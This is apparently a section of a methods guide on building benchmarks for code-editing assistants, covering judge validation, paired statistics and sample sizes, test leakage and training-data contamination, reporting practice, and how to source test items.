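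To check whether a model judge's scores are right, a researcher has to compare them with people's scores. *DevBench* did this for 450 completions and found a correlation of 0.81 between the judge's scores and the average human score, with large disagreements in 11% of cases. The judge wasn't told which model had written the code, and it came from a different company than the models it graded. Even so, it rated Mistral's completions far above GPT-5.5's, although GPT-5.5 passed many more tests. Agreement with people about whether code looks helpful is weak evidence that the code works, so researchers should also test the judge on completions with known test results.

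Overall agreement can also hide problems, since a judge might match people almost perfectly on obvious items and do no better than chance on contested ones. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports a judge's agreement separately according to how far people agree with each other. *Bias in the Loop* recommends swapping the order of the answers and reporting how much irrelevant cues change the verdict. In its tests, adding a distraction to the prompt lowered one judge's accuracy from 77.46% to 62.51%, even though the code was unchanged.

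### Step 8: Work out how many items are needed

Matched conditions make a comparison more precise, because each item serves as its own control. Suppose 200 items run with and without the history. Adding it turns 30 failures into passes (b) and 10 passes into failures (c). The other 160 results stay the same. The gain is (30 − 10) / 200, or 10 points, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(40 − 20² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.031

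or 3.1 points. A 95% interval runs from about 4 to 16 points. McNemar's test, which asks how often 40 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10, gives a p-value of about 0.002.

If the researcher had used different items for the two conditions, with scores of 65% and 75%, the standard error would be 4.6 points and the interval would run from 1 to 19. With 41 matched items, as many as APEval has in each group, 6 gains and 2 losses would give nearly the same improvement, but a standard error of 6.7 points would make it too uncertain to use.

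Smaller effects take many more items to detect. If the result changes on a fifth of the items, detecting a 10-point gain with 80% probability takes about 155 items, and a 5-point gain takes about 625. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes this kind of calculation.

The interaction is harder to measure precisely than a single gain because it combines four scores. With the invented scores above and 200 items, its standard error would be about 6.4 points if the four results on each item were unrelated, giving the 20-point interaction an interval from roughly 7 to 33. Items that are easy in one condition are usually easier in the others too, which tends to narrow the interval. Researchers can estimate the actual standard error by calculating the interaction separately for each item and using the spread of those values.

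Running each item several times also helps, because a model can pass once and fail the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this variation usually adds more uncertainty to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval's 164 problems, two models scoring near 50% have to differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable if each gets one attempt per problem and only their overall scores are compared. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over many attempts reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which four attempts per question halve the variance of a score and six attempts reduce it only slightly further. Miller advises against lowering the variance by making the model less random, since that changes the behaviour being tested.

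Sibling items, however, raise the standard error because, like EDIT-Bench's translated requests, they aren't independent. Miller recommends calculating the standard error by group, and found that ignoring the groups in one reading test made it look a third of its correct size. If the gains on sibling items have a correlation of 0.2, 200 items in groups of six carry about as much information as 100 independent ones. The standard error of the 10-point gain then rises from 3.1 to about 4.4 points. A report should therefore give the number of files as well as items.

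### Step 9: Look for leaks

When a test comes from a real project, a model may find the answer where it shouldn't be, usually in code that the programmer wrote later. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards more realistic evaluation of LLM-based code generation*, measured this effect with HumanEvo, a set of 400 functions from Python and Java projects. They ran each task twice, once with the latest version of the project and once with the version from just before the programmer added the function.

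In one comparison, GPT-4 solved 34.5% of the Python tasks with the latest version of the code and 26.5% with the restored version. Zheng and colleagues report that the later code inflated scores by 10.0% to 61.1%, measured as the share of the higher score that was lost with the restored version. The 61.1% figure comes from a model whose score fell from 18.0% to 7.0%, so the later code had more than doubled its score. The models are old, but a newer model that searches a project more thoroughly would probably find such code more often.

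Using the latest version of the project can also remove useful code. In one example, a programmer replaced a class with a function that did a similar job, then deleted the class. The programmer could look at the class while writing the function, but a model given the latest version can't. Restoring the earlier version solves both problems if the researcher restores everything, including tests, documentation and release notes. For the refund item, a later changelog line such as "refunds now round to cents" would reveal the answer.

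A model can also get the answer from its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce either the published fix or exact wording from the task description for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 solved one task whose tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention. Its reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes.

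Writing new code and keeping it private is the best way to keep test data out of a model's training data. Where that isn't possible, splitting the data by date helps. Kikuta trained on conversations up to October 2024 and tested on those from January 2025 onwards. But this only keeps the test data out of Kikuta's own training set, and a commercial model released later may have been trained on conversations from both periods.

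Nobody should be able to solve the refund item from the file alone, so a model that scores well under C has probably seen the answer or found a clue that the author missed.

The history can also contain the answer. If the programmer rounded `refund_total`, undid it and then asked for help, a model could restore the deleted line. The researcher can run the hidden tests on every earlier version in the history and remove any item where one of those versions passes. A program that always repeats the last edit in the most similar function is also a useful baseline. It would solve the original refund item but fail the conflict item. It would also fail the sibling about quotes, because both functions are equally similar.

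### Step 10: Report enough to repeat the result

The report should give the score for each of the four conditions, the gain from each source, the interaction between sources and the control results, all with their margins of error, because a single average would hide most of what the design measures.

A benchmark should also publish its prompts, because their format can change the results. Jiang and colleagues put the history first, then the code, then the instruction, to match the order of events. This order also saves computing time, since the editor can reuse its computation for the earlier parts when only the later ones change. A researcher has to decide whether to show the history as complete versions or as changed lines, and whether the model returns the whole file or only the edit. When a source is missing, the prompt should leave out its heading too, because an empty section called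 "recent edits" would suggest that the programmer hadn't made any. Worked examples should match the condition, so that a model without an instruction doesn't see an example that has one.

The benchmark should report response time alongside the score. A programmer who has typed "same for refunds" may wait several seconds, but an unrequested suggestion has to arrive before they type the next line. Researchers could set a time limit for each condition, with or without an instruction, and count a late answer as no suggestion. Publishing the median time and the slowest 5% would let readers apply their own limits.

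A benchmark for assistants that can stay silent should also report how accuracy changes with the number of suggestions. Kikuta added a small model to decide whether to show the user a list of five predicted requests. With GPT-6.1 Sol making the predictions, the list contained the user's actual request in 47% of cases. Showing only the 28% of lists that the small model rated most promising raised this rate to 62%, but would have withheld 63% of the correct predictions. Which setting is better depends on how much a wrong suggestion disrupts the user.

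### Written or collected items

Because the refund item is invented, its author knows the intent, can write all six siblings, and doesn't expose anyone's code. But a test made only of invented items would measure whether a model can combine the three sources, not how often programmers need it to. Invented histories are also likely to be too tidy. A real one might contain twenty edits in four files, with half the edits unrelated to refunds. The simulated recordings in the ProCodeBench study showed that having language models write the histories doesn't solve this problem.

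Collected sessions include programmers' detours and real wording, but usable test items are rare. EDIT-Bench managed to provide tests for only 4% of the edits that users had accepted. If one in ten of those testable edits needed the history, which is a guess, 200 items would require about 50,000 accepted edits. Researchers would also have to ask each programmer what they wanted, ideally just after they accept or reject an edit, while they still remember.

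In Kikuta's results, GPT-6.1 Sol predicted, without seeing the requests, 57% of those that contained nothing new, such as requests to correct an error, but only 18% of those that introduced new information. Many items in a test built from collected requests will therefore need the instruction, whatever the history contains.

A mixed approach looks most practical. With permission, the researcher records real sessions and picks out moments when a short request depended on recent edits. A programmer then rewrites the code for a different subject but keeps the sequence of edits, the detours and the wording of the request. The rewritten items can have siblings and controls like the refund item, and they don't reveal the original code. Testing models on a smaller, private set of unaltered sessions as well would show whether they rank in the same order on both sets. Running the four conditions on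 a random sample of recorded requests would also measure how often a programmer's request can't be understood without the edits that came before it, a figure nobody has published.
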